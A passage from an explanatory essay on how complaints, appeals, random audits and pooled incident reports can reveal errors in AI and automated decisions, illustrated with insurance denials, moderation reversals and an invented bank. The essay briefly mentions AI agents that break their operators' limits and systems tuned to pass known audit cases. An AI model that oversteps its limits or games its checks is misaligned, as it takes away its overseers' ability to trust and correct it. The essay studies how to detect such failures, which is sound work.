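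Other submissions were long and incoherent, or relied on laws and past decisions that did not exist. Caseworkers had to check these claims. In some types of case, heavy use of AI also seemed to make people more entrenched and more likely to ask an ombudsman for a final decision. Professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of any compensation, sent similar submissions on a larger scale. Some answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple errors.

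Australia's financial complaints authority has had similar trouble. It told Capital Brief that complaints written with AI sometimes use legal arguments that don't apply in Australia (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*). Its caseload grew by 23% in a year, to over 30,000 complaints between January and March 2026, but it did not say how much of the increase was due to AI.

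AI can also tell people where to complain. The European Ombudsman (2026), which investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 in 2024. It believes part of the increase came from AI tools that suggested the office to people seeking help. Inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492, or about six more for every 100 additional complaints, compared with 18 per 100 complaints in 2024. Many of the new complaints may have been outside the office's remit, a problem it has taken steps to address. Limited staff could also have held inquiries down.

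None of these organisations gives a success rate for complaints written with AI, so we cannot tell from their evidence whether AI helps people win. Simply comparing success rates with and without AI could also mislead, because people who turn to AI may have weaker cases, or good cases they would otherwise have struggled to explain. A fair test would offer AI help to a random half of complainants, then compare how many justified complaints and how many unfounded ones succeed in each half.

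AI will probably help more with describing symptoms than with diagnosing them. A chatbot can turn the courier's scattered notes into a clear account of her income, her past loan and the refusal. It can also suggest that she ask for a copy of her file, where she might find the wrong judgment. But it has not seen the file or the bank's model, so it can only guess why the bank refused her. A confident guess about discrimination or a miscalculated ratio could lead the reviewer to look in the wrong place. Making complaints easier to write may also raise the false complaint rate.

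Some complaint offices would rather hear what happened than what caused it. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) advises agencies that AI does not matter if they can understand the problem. The office's complaint form begins by asking people to describe what happened in their own words. The Financial Ombudsman Service also wants consumers to say in their own voice what happened and how it affected them.

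The Service receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, even though about three-quarters of UK financial firms use it. This could mean that the systems work well, but customers who do not know that AI played a part will not mention it. The Service wants firms to explain to both it and the consumer how AI contributed to a result.

### When a symptom is enough

A complainant does not need to be able to say what went wrong if the organisation that runs the system has to investigate and has the records to do so. For example, Claude Code's users reported symptoms such as forgetfulness, and Anthropic's engineers found the causes.

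A bank could offer the courier something similar without a full investigation. It could send every complainant a copy of their file, correct any mistakes and run the application again. If it had already trained 100 equally good models, it could also run the application through all of them with little extra computing and pass the cases on which they disagree most to an employee. Neither check requires the complainant to know what went wrong. It matters that the checks take little work because, at the invented bank with an error rate of 0.1%, only one complaint in 68 concerns a wrong refusal.

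This arrangement fails if the organisation would rather defend the system than examine it. Anthropic stood to lose customers if Claude Code stayed bad, whereas the Post Office stood to lose hundreds of prosecutions if Horizon was faulty. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position. A bank has less incentive either way, because it loses little when it wrongly refuses one van loan. Someone other than the bank may need the power to demand the records and check them.

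It also fails if the reviewer uses the faulty system to check its own output. Running an unchanged application through the same model will produce the same refusal, just as a second look at Horizon's accounts would show the same shortfall. The reviewer needs an independent source, such as the cash in the branch, the courier's bank statements or a different model.

The records may also no longer exist. Before Horizon, some subpostmasters used a system called Capture, which Beamish described as faulty and reliant on corrupted floppy disks. When he first raised these cases, the Post Office said it had no information about Capture, so campaigners had to work out how it operated from the accounts of people who came forward. The first case has now reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing it. The subpostmaster has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting.

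## What do successful appeals reveal about decisions nobody contests?

Most people who receive an unfavourable decision never contest it. A high success rate among those who do appeal is compatible with almost any number of errors in the uncontested decisions.

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

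| What happened to the denial | Share of all denials | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed, at least in part | 9.3% | 380,000 |
| Appealed and upheld | 2.2% | 91,000 |
| Never appealed | 88.5% | 3,630,000 |

Suppose that every reversal corrected an error and every upheld denial was right. The appeals alone then show only that between 9.3% and 97.8% of all denials were wrong. The share would be 9.3% if every denial that nobody appealed was right, and 97.8% if all of them were wrong.

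KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the reversal rate for 2025 at 67%. The drop from 80.7% is not good evidence that the original decisions improved, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers. Insurers only had to publish percentages, not the number of appeals, so these reports don't show what share of all denials were reversed.

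Both sets of figures mix human and automated decisions. Insurers use AI to help review requests, but they do not have to report which denials it contributed to. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using AI.

### Why appealed denials differ from the rest

Appealing takes effort, so people are more likely to do it when they expect to win. A doctor who knows that a request met the coverage rules has more reason to appeal than one who asked for a doubtful treatment. Appealed denials will then include a larger share of errors than uncontested ones. But some patients with strong cases never appeal because they are too ill or don't know how.

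A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows the mistake of treating appealed denials as representative of all denials. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth cut off elderly patients' care using nH Predict, an AI model with a "90% error rate". They base that figure on an allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a number taken from a study of a different insurance market. On these figures, about 18 in every 10,000 denials would be reversed, and the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. The case was still in progress in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs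 Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

A federal audit of Medicare Advantage provides a better estimate. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, 2022) examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts compared the eligible cases with Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians reviewed those that depended on medical need. The audit estimated that 13% of the denied requests had met the rules.

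KFF reports that in the same year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those appealed. Using the reversal rate as the error rate for all denials would therefore have overstated errors about sixfold.

The audit also suggests that about 6% to 14% of uncontested denials were wrong. Of every 1,000 denials, about 130 were wrong and 75 were appealed. If all 75 appealed denials were wrong, the other 55 errors were among the 925 uncontested denials, or about 6%. If none of the 75 was wrong, all 130 errors were among the 925, or 14%. The true range could be several points higher or lower, because the sample was small and covered one week at the largest insurers.

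### Using reversals to set a minimum

Three researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accept in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that appeals are too selective to estimate all errors, but argue that appeals can still set a minimum (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026).

Suppose a platform's AI system removes posts, and the platform restores some of them after users appeal. If each restored post was wrongly removed, the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, no matter who appealed or why. If only the angriest users appeal, the true number may be far higher than this minimum, but it cannot be lower.

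This reasoning requires several conditions. Every reversal must concern a removal in the group under examination, and the platform must count it only once. The second reviewer must have the same evidence as the first and apply the same rules just as strictly. The reversal must also be right. Since reviewers make mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues allow for a share ε of reversals that did not correct a real error:

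wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

"Wrongful" means contrary to the platform's own rules, so the minimum does not cover posts that the platform removed correctly under a bad rule.

In the paper's illustration, a platform has promised in advance that no more than 3% of its removals in a certain group will be wrongful. It removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%, on appeal. The promise allowed at most 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform has missed its target unless it is prepared to say that at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were mistakes.

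The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal to learn that it has broken its promise. If all the reversals are sound, it will know once their count passes 30,000, about 64% of the eventual total.

Reports from users can set a similar limit for the opposite error, leaving up posts that break the rules. Suppose the system removes a million posts, and the platform takes down another 140,000 only after users report them. Even if all the original removals were right, the system caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violating posts, or 87.7%. It missed a 95% target, as long as the count includes violating posts that other parts of the platform removed.

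The paper is theoretical and contains no results from Meta or any other platform. A low number of reversals doesn't prove that moderation is good. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, for example, reversals cannot exceed the 3% limit, however bad the decisions are. A platform could also keep the number down by rejecting appeals, which would leave more wrongful removals in place.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that it neither defines accuracy nor requires a target in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of removals it did not reverse, and then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. According to European Commission figures they cite, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them.

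### Reversals based on new evidence

The 9.3% figure for Medicare Advantage is a minimum only if the people who reversed the denials had the same evidence as those who issued them. KFF cautions that a high reversal rate could mean the original requests lacked required documents. Suppose a doctor forgets to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal. The insurer denied treatment the patient needed, but the evidence it had at the time justified the denial.

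Nobody outside the insurers can tell from these figures how many reversals were like this, but anyone can calculate how many it would take to change a conclusion. Suppose an insurer had promised that no more than 5% of its denials would be wrong on the evidence, and its appeals matched the 2024 totals. It would have broken that promise unless new documents or mistakes in granting appeals accounted for more than 46% of its reversals. If it had promised no more than 9%, that threshold would fall to about 3% of reversals.

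Insurers may also be more lenient on appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's watchdog has suggested that this gives insurers an incentive to review their denials closely, and KFF notes that it may help explain Medicare Advantage's higher reversal rate. In 2025 insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Neither has an automatic outside review. The prospect of review makes reversals better evidence of error if it makes insurers more careful, but worse evidence if it leads them to concede doubtful cases to avoid trouble.

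Reversals by outside reviewers can have the same problem. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* describes research in New York, where reviewers overturned 43.1% of contested denials by Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield and 85% of those by a smaller insurer, Centers Plan for Healthy Living. The researchers assumed that the overturned denials were wrong, but acknowledged that reviewers may have received more information than the insurers had.

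The minimum number of errors that successful appeals reveal can be too low to be useful, even if every reversal is correct. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, consumers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. Insurers therefore reversed less than 0.4% of all denials, and there could be almost any number of errors among the rest.

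### How many decisions must an audit check?

A random audit also covers people who never complain, but it takes a large sample to show that errors are rare.

Suppose the courier's bank wants to show that no more than 0.1% of its refusals are wrong on the evidence. If exactly 0.1% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors among n randomly chosen refusals would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. So if auditors check 3,000 refusals and find no errors, the bank can rule out an error rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. If they find one error, the sample has to be about 4,700 to give the same confidence.

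A bank's true error rate has to be well below 0.1% for it to pass this test reliably. If the rate were 0.05%, the auditors would still find at least one error in 3,000 refusals about 78% of the time. A bank that passed would also learn little about the error rate in small groups. To reach the same conclusion about couriers, it would have to audit about 3,000 refusals of couriers.

An audit is also an inefficient way to find errors to correct. At the invented bank with an error rate of 0.1%, 3,000 randomly chosen refusals would include about three wrong ones, while the 2,028 complaints would include 30. Reading the complaints would help more people, but the bank would need the audit to learn that about 70 others had been wrongly refused and had not complained.

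The number of reversals can expose a faulty audit. Suppose an audit indicates, with 95% confidence, that a platform made at most 20,000 wrongful removals, but the platform has already reversed 47,000. Then the audit is probably wrong, or the platform has miscounted its reversals or granted many appeals by mistake. Agarwal and colleagues show that this comparison is a poor test of the moderation itself. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, its upper limit rises too, so the two numbers will rarely conflict.

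### Audits of unemployment claims

Each week, US states randomly sample the unemployment claims they have denied, and the US Department of Labor uses investigations of these cases to estimate how often the denials are right. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) gives the national results for 2023. A denial counts as improper if the worker was entitled to benefits under the law and the facts.

| Reason for the denial | Improper denials | Improper denials the agency had already resolved | Improper denials that normal procedures could not detect |
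|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough past work or earnings | 11.3% | 13% | 45% |
| How the worker left the job | 11.1% | 2% | 21% |
| Other reasons, such as not looking for work | 12.9% | 10% | 38% |

The last two columns are shares of the improper denials. Agencies had resolved very few of these denials when the investigations ended, although some workers may have won appeals later.

The investigators read the file but also conduct new interviews and collect new information, so they can discover that a denial was factually wrong even when the agency correctly handled the information it had. Normal procedures could not have detected 45% of the improper denials that were based on past work or earnings. An auditor who only reread the files would probably have missed many of these.

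Audits can also help locate a fault. In Georgia, 35% of denials based on past work or earnings were improper, about three times the national rate. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors investigators found in these denials. A worker whose employer had underreported her wages might have known only that the state had turned her down. Georgia's sample had just 146 cases, so the 35% is imprecise, but the difference from the national rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

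### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Reviewing randomly chosen decisions does not guarantee that they improve. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans whose benefits claims were denied. For years, a team of lawyers reviewed a random 5–10% of the Board judges' draft decisions. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could then correct the draft.

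*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether the reviews worked. The Board had chosen the drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been similar in other respects. If the reviews had corrected many important errors, fewer of the reviewed cases should have been appealed or remanded (sent back to the Board by a court). The study found no appreciable effect on either.

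David Ames, who had once headed the Board's quality review office, and his co-authors concluded from internal records that the quality review programme was probably ineffective by design. It was supposed to correct errors, but the Board also used it to measure its own accuracy, and meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the Board continued to claim 94% accuracy as it increased its output to 85,000 cases in a year. Ames called the 94% figure an "essentially arbitrary number".

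The Board's own score could not have revealed the problem. The researchers needed results from outside the programme, and those existed because veterans had continued to appeal.

### Should individuals contest decisions, or should auditors test the system?

Legal scholars disagree about how much individual appeals can do to correct errors. In the Psyche article *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq argues that people should have a right to a well-calibrated system, enforced by mandatory audits or an ombudsman, and that appeals against single decisions are a poor substitute.

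One of Huq's reasons is that wealthier people are better able to appeal. Suppose an algorithm that predicts exam grades favours rich schools. Well-off families could appeal grades that were too low and keep any that were too high. Some parents might persuade a reviewer to raise a low grade that was correct, which would add an error. The concern about unequal access is realistic, since injured patients from New Zealand's most deprived areas were much less likely to complain.

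Huq also cites research since the 1950s in which adding human judgement to a statistical prediction tended to produce more mistakes. This is a good argument against letting a loan officer replace the model's estimate with a hunch. It is weaker when an appeal corrects the information the model used, as with the court judgment in the courier's file, because the lender can then rerun the model.

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, is a strong case for testing the system as a whole. It flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and a later investigation found that about 85% of these flags were false. Checking 20 randomly chosen flags would have turned up about 17 false ones, without anyone having to appeal. Human review was also unreliable, since about 44% of the fraud findings were still false when staff worked with the system.

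In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that recent American proposals focus on regulating whole systems in advance. They argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people are entitled to fair procedures. Because they present this right mainly as an addition to system-wide regulation, they can accept much of Huq's case for audits and still reject the idea that audits are enough.

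The example of the invented bank suggests why audits and appeals are both necessary. An audit of 3,000 of the 100,000 refusals would include, on average, only three of the 100 people the bank wrongly refused. The other 97 would benefit only if the audit revealed a fault the bank could correct for everyone. If their cases had nothing in common, an appeal would be their only remedy. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that appeals can also uncover systemic errors.

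People who rarely complain still depend on audits. An audit might find the system's fault years later, but the courier, who does complain, needs the van now.

### When the auditor shares the system's blind spot

An audit misses an error if the auditor makes the same mistake as the system. One Medicare Advantage insurer denied a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The insurer's criteria allowed only one such device every five years, but Medicare's rules had no such limit. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted the denial as an error because its reviewers applied Medicare's rules and judged that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. An auditor using the insurer's criteria would have marked the denial as correct, and a reviewer using them would have rejected an appeal.

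The insurer would then have had a clean audit and few reversals, and each would have seemed to confirm the other. Agarwal and colleagues warn that in content moderation, the system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors may all misread a rule in the same way. A similar problem arises when developers adjust a system until it performs well on a known set of audit cases. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using varied evaluators and regularly replacing the test cases, but they expect this only to reduce the risk. Reviewers who are less capable than the system may also have blind spots.

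Independent auditors are still limited to the evidence they can obtain. The Labor Department's investigators can ask an unemployed worker what happened at her last job, but they can't find out by interviewing anyone whether the courier would have repaid a loan she never received. To find such errors, the bank would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

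## Can many weak complaints add up to reliable evidence?

At the hypothetical bank with an error rate of 0.1%, 100,000 refusals produce about 2,028 complaints, of which only 30 are justified, so a reviewer has little reason to believe any single complaint. But unfounded complaints tend to arrive at a fairly steady rate, so if one group of applicants, one version of the model or one week produces far more complaints than usual, a fault may be the cause.

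Pooling matters more for AI than for ordinary software, where an engineer can often use a single bug report to find the faulty code. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) explains that an AI model has no such line of code to find, so developers need many reports of the same problem. In the study, ten AI practitioners looked through people's descriptions of mistakes by a model that detected glasses in photographs, and they found consistent patterns of failure even though the model was over 99% accurate. But unlike someone checking a photograph for glasses, the courier can't see whether the bank misjudged her.

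### Why it matters where the errors fall

Even if nothing changes at the bank, the number of complaints varies by chance, typically by about 45 in either direction. Suppose a faulty update turns 100 correct refusals into wrong ones, spread evenly across all applicants. About 30 of those 100 people will now complain, compared with two before, so the total rises by 28. The bank has doubled its errors, but the increase is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

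Now suppose that all 100 are couriers, and that the bank refused 1,000 couriers in all. About 20 of them would normally complain. With the fault, about 48 do, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million.

| Where the 100 extra errors fall | Usual complaints | Complaints with the fault | Chance variation | Increase as a multiple of chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across all 100,000 refusals | 2,028 | 2,056 | 45 | 0.6 |
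| In one week with 2,000 refusals | 41 | 69 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Among 1,000 refused couriers | 20 | 48 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

The pattern also makes each courier's complaint more credible. About one in ten of their refusals is now wrong, so roughly 30 of the 48 complaints are justified. The chance that a given complaint is right rises from 1.5%, when the reviewer read it alone, to about 63%, even though the courier who sent it provided no new evidence.

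A bank that checks many groups will find some high numbers by luck. If it divides its refusals into 100 groups of 1,000, about two of them will have 30 or more complaints even if there is no fault. Thirty complaints from couriers would therefore be weak evidence if the bank had searched for the group with the most complaints, but 48 would still stand out.

### Testing each group as reports arrive

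*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that a bank, a regulator or a campaign group could run on incoming reports. Whoever runs the test starts by defining the bad result, such as the refusal of a well-qualified applicant, and listing the groups to check. The groups can overlap, so a woman of 30 may count among women, people in their thirties and women in their thirties.

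The organisation then finds each group's share of the reference population, meaning everyone who could have had the bad result. If couriers make up 1% of loan applicants and send 1% of the reports, they are not overrepresented. The organisation chooses how much overrepresentation to tolerate, say 1.75 times a group's share of the population, and flags any group that convincingly exceeds that limit.

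Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every report would eventually produce a false alarm. One of the paper's solutions works like gambling. A gambler starts with a dollar for each group and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from that group. The odds would be fair if the group were exactly at the limit. If the group is at or below the limit, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance of the dollar ever growing to $290 is at most one in 290. With 29 groups, the chance that luck alone takes any of them to $290 is at most 10%. The organisation can therefore check after every report and flag a group as soon as its dollar reaches $290.

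A flagged group is overrepresented in the reports, but it has not necessarily suffered more harm. Its members may just report more. The two explanations multiply:

overrepresentation in reports = relative rate of harm × relative number of reports per harm

Suppose couriers' share of reports is 1.75 times their share of applicants, and they send at most 25% more reports per harm than the average applicant. Then their rate of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

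The weak point is the 25%, because nobody can work it out from the reports. If couriers had a trade association that helped them complain, 4% of correctly refused couriers might complain instead of 2%. The bank would then receive about 40 complaints from them instead of 20 without making any more errors.

The minimum can also be much too low. In the example with the faulty update, couriers are 1% of the refused applicants and make 2.3% of the complaints, but the bank wrongly refuses them at about 50 times the average rate. Unfounded complaints from everyone else hide most of the difference. The bank could estimate the number of errors more accurately if it knew how often people complain about right and wrong refusals, but it would need something like a random audit to learn those two rates. Each additional error adds 0.28 complaints on average, so 28 additional complaints imply about 100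 errors. Dai and colleagues give a general formula for this calculation.

### Vaccine side effects and mortgage refusals

The researchers first tried their method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from the US vaccine side effect database in the order they arrived in 2021 and checked 29 groups defined by age and sex.

Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the statistical method and the limit. The alarm would have come between 22 February and 20 April. The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612 reports, in May or early June. The US did not authorise the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 until May.

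These numbers are impressively small, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021, someone would have had to pick out myocarditis from all the conditions people were reporting. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors' published case reports could have prompted that choice.

Their other test used 183,000 refusals by three of the largest US mortgage lenders in 2019. A refusal counted as a harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income, and applicants were divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated complaints in three ways. The table shows the average number of reports before the gambling-style test raised its first alarm.

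| Who reported | Limit of 1.2 times | Limit of 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants in good financial health | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 9,977 |
| Mostly applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 4,629 |

The groups that this test flagged had actually suffered such refusals at 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate. The test flagged groups soonest when applicants in poor financial health sent most of the reports, but those groups were generally somewhat less badly affected. A faster, approximate test did worse in one setting, where the flagged groups' true rate averaged only 1.05 times the average, which is close to a false alarm.

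If 2% of these 183,000 applicants had complained, there would have been about 3,660 reports, which is more than enough for the lower limit but too few on average for the higher one. A lender that expects some groups to complain much more readily than others has to set a high limit, so it may wait years for an answer. A healthy debt ratio doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, since the lender may have had another good reason. The experiment shows that complaints could reveal an unequal pattern of refusals, but somebody would still have to investigate it.

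### How drug regulators use weak reports

Drug regulators have pooled weak reports for decades. A doctor whose patient develops liver damage after taking a new medicine usually cannot tell whether the medicine caused it, and the regulator may not know how many people have taken the medicine. Regulators can work without that number by using disproportionality analysis, which compares how often liver damage appears in reports about the medicine with how often it appears in reports about other medicines.

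Suppose a regulator has 500 reports about the new medicine, and 25 of them (5%) mention liver damage. Among 100,000 reports about other medicines, 1,000 (1%) mention it. Liver damage is five times as common in reports about the new medicine. This ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not mean the medicine makes liver damage five times as likely. A medicine with very few other side effects could have the same ratio because there is little else to report.

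This comparison can still work when reporting systems miss almost every case, as those in the Dutch hospitals did, provided they miss the same proportion for every medicine and side effect. The ratio then stays the same, although the regulator has fewer reports to work with. The comparison fails when reporting is uneven, for instance because doctors watch a new medicine more closely than an old one.

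Regulators also need a background rate, or how often the illness occurs in people who have not taken the medicine. For myocarditis, Dai and colleagues cite an expected rate of at most two cases per million vaccine doses. Ten million doses of a harmless vaccine could be followed by up to 20 cases, and each patient might sincerely blame the vaccine. The real risk to young men became clear because there were more cases among them than coincidence could explain.

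Bendectin, the morning sickness drug in the *Daubert* case, shows how a false alarm can arise. If 100,000 women took a harmless drug while pregnant, 2,000 to 3,000 of them would still have a baby with a birth defect, because that is the usual rate. Many of these women would reasonably suspect the drug. The manufacturer withdrew Bendectin in 1983 after a wave of lawsuits, but studies comparing large numbers of pregnancies found no convincing evidence that it caused birth defects. US regulators approved the same combination of ingredients in 2013.

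### Does a system like this exist for AI?

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, by Dai and colleagues, proposes a scheme in which people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain findings trigger action, such as withdrawing an update. A developer that ran the scheme itself could fix problems quickly, but could also ignore or hide them. An outside organisation could put pressure on the developer, but would know less about the system and might run out of money. When the researchers revised the proposal in June 2026, they knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

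The newer official schemes in the US mostly collect reports from AI developers and workers. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Federal guidance that month dealt with AI agents that break their operators' limits. New York's attorney general has opened a portal where AI workers can confidentially report unsafe conduct, as Laguerre (2026) reports in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*. The courier can't report her refusal through any of these. New York's RAISE Act requires reports from the developers of the most advanced models, but Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that there are still no standards for AI incident reports.

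Medicine has the closest equivalents. Anyone in the UK can use the Yellow Card scheme to report a side effect or a wrong diagnosis caused by a medical device (*Report a problem with a medicine or medical device*, 2014), which would include a device that uses AI. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, evidently thinks the scheme could detect harm from AI devices better, since it used its 2026 *Patient safety essay competition* to ask medical and pharmacy students for practical ways to improve detection. An American hospital system has also pooled notes from clinicians, rather than patients, about mistakes by an AI tool that writes up appointments. Dai and colleagues report that a first analysis found types of error that might affect patients' safety.

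Several public databases accept reports about any AI system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting schemes run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The schemes asked for incompatible information and often did not share it. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and only three schemes allowed anonymous reports. The researchers have built a shared form that can send one report to several organisations, and an early demonstration is online. This would make it easier to pool complaints, but analysts would also need to compare the complaints about a bank with the number of people it refused, which no reporting form can supply.

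Without that number, raw counts can be very misleading. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026) explain that a count depends on how much people use a system, how often it harms them and how readily they report the harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries covered two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase must have come from three entries that each covered many people, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly reported failures by AI agents, also cautions against reading its records as rates of failure in use.

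Researchers can also look for complaints posted elsewhere. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that automatically sorts social media posts about harm from AI, so that researchers can spot new problems as soon as people write about them. The paper presents this as a way to find problems and still recommends interviews and community audits to understand them. Developers have good reason to pay attention to complaints, because their own monitoring misses many problems. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

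### When publicity looks like a fault

Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that the bank treats couriers unfairly, and the story prompts 4.8% of correctly refused couriers to complain instead of 2%. The bank receives 48 complaints from them, as many as when it wrongly refused another 100 couriers, so it cannot tell from the number of complaints whether the story or wrongful refusals caused the increase.

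A small audit can show whether a real fault or the newspaper caused the rise in complaints. If the bank checks 50 randomly chosen refusals of couriers, it will find about five errors if the fault is real, with only a 0.5% chance of finding none. If the newspaper caused the rise, the chance of finding none is 95%. Showing that errors are rare across all refusals took an audit of about 3,000, but this audit can be smaller because the complaints have narrowed the search to couriers.

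Publicity has the same effect when the problem is real, as with Tesla's phantom braking. People can also organise to flood a scheme with reports, as they do when they leave hostile reviews of a film they haven't seen.

Reports about TruDi, a sinus surgery device, show how hard it can be to separate these causes. The US Food and Drug Administration received eight reports of malfunctions or injury in the device's first three years or so on the market, and at least 100 since the manufacturer added AI in 2021, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The reports are unconfirmed, and the second period is longer. The AI may have made the device worse, but surgeons may also have used it more often, or become quicker to report problems once they knew AI was involved. A jump this large deserves an investigation. To interpret it, investigators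 would need to know how many operations used the device before and after the change.

Making complaints easier to file can raise the numbers too. The MHRA plans to simplify Yellow Card reporting (Marshall, 2026, *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*). If reports about every product then doubled, a comparison with the previous year would suggest that all of them had become more dangerous. Disproportionality analysis would largely avoid this mistake, because each product's share of the reports would stay the same. It would still go wrong if the new form appealed mainly to younger patients, because the medicines they take would make up a larger share of the reports.

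### Faults that pooling misses

Errors spread evenly across all applicants are hard to detect. The invented bank would have to wrongly refuse about 480 more people, raising its error rate from 0.1% to nearly 0.6%, before total complaints rose by three times their chance variation. Databases of single incidents also miss some widespread harms. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of incidents one by one, does not capture harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses from automation.

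A fault that has existed from the beginning may also escape notice. Unlike Claude Code's regular users, a bank whose model has always been too strict has no better period to compare with. Its usual 2,028 complaints already include those from people the model wrongly refuses. Comparing groups may reveal the fault if the model is stricter with couriers than with everyone else, but if it is equally strict with everybody, the bank would need figures from another lender or an audit.

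Some groups are too small for complaints to reveal an error reliably. Suppose the model wrongly refuses everyone in a group of ten. About three of them will complain, when normally none would. But if the bank divides its 100,000 refusals into 10,000 groups of ten, about nine of these groups will have three or more complaints by chance. The bank could investigate them all, but it would spend most of its effort on coincidences.

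The bank also has to know what the affected people have in common. People who, like the courier, have a namesake's court judgment in their file could have any job, age or address, so their complaints would be scattered across every group the bank checks. But if reviewers recorded the cause whenever they corrected a file, even ten such corrections might show that the bank's data supplier was matching court judgments to people by name alone.

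## Do complaints catch less as AI systems become more capable?

A more capable system makes fewer errors, but that alone does not change the share of errors that complaints catch. If 30% of the applicants a bank wrongly refuses complain, and a reviewer recognises 90% of those complaints as justified, complaints catch 27% of the errors, whether the bank makes 10,000 or 100. The share falls if the remaining errors are harder to notice, or if reviewers become worse at recognising them.

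There is good evidence that newer AI models make fewer errors, and that in some fields human reviewers already do worse than the systems they check. It is much less certain that the people affected notice a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the invented bank with 100,000 refusals hires a reviewer who correctly judges 90% of justified complaints and 90% of unjustified ones. She reverses 90% of the wrong refusals that reach her, but also 10% of the correct ones, which become wrong approvals.

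| Error rate before review | Errors before review | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
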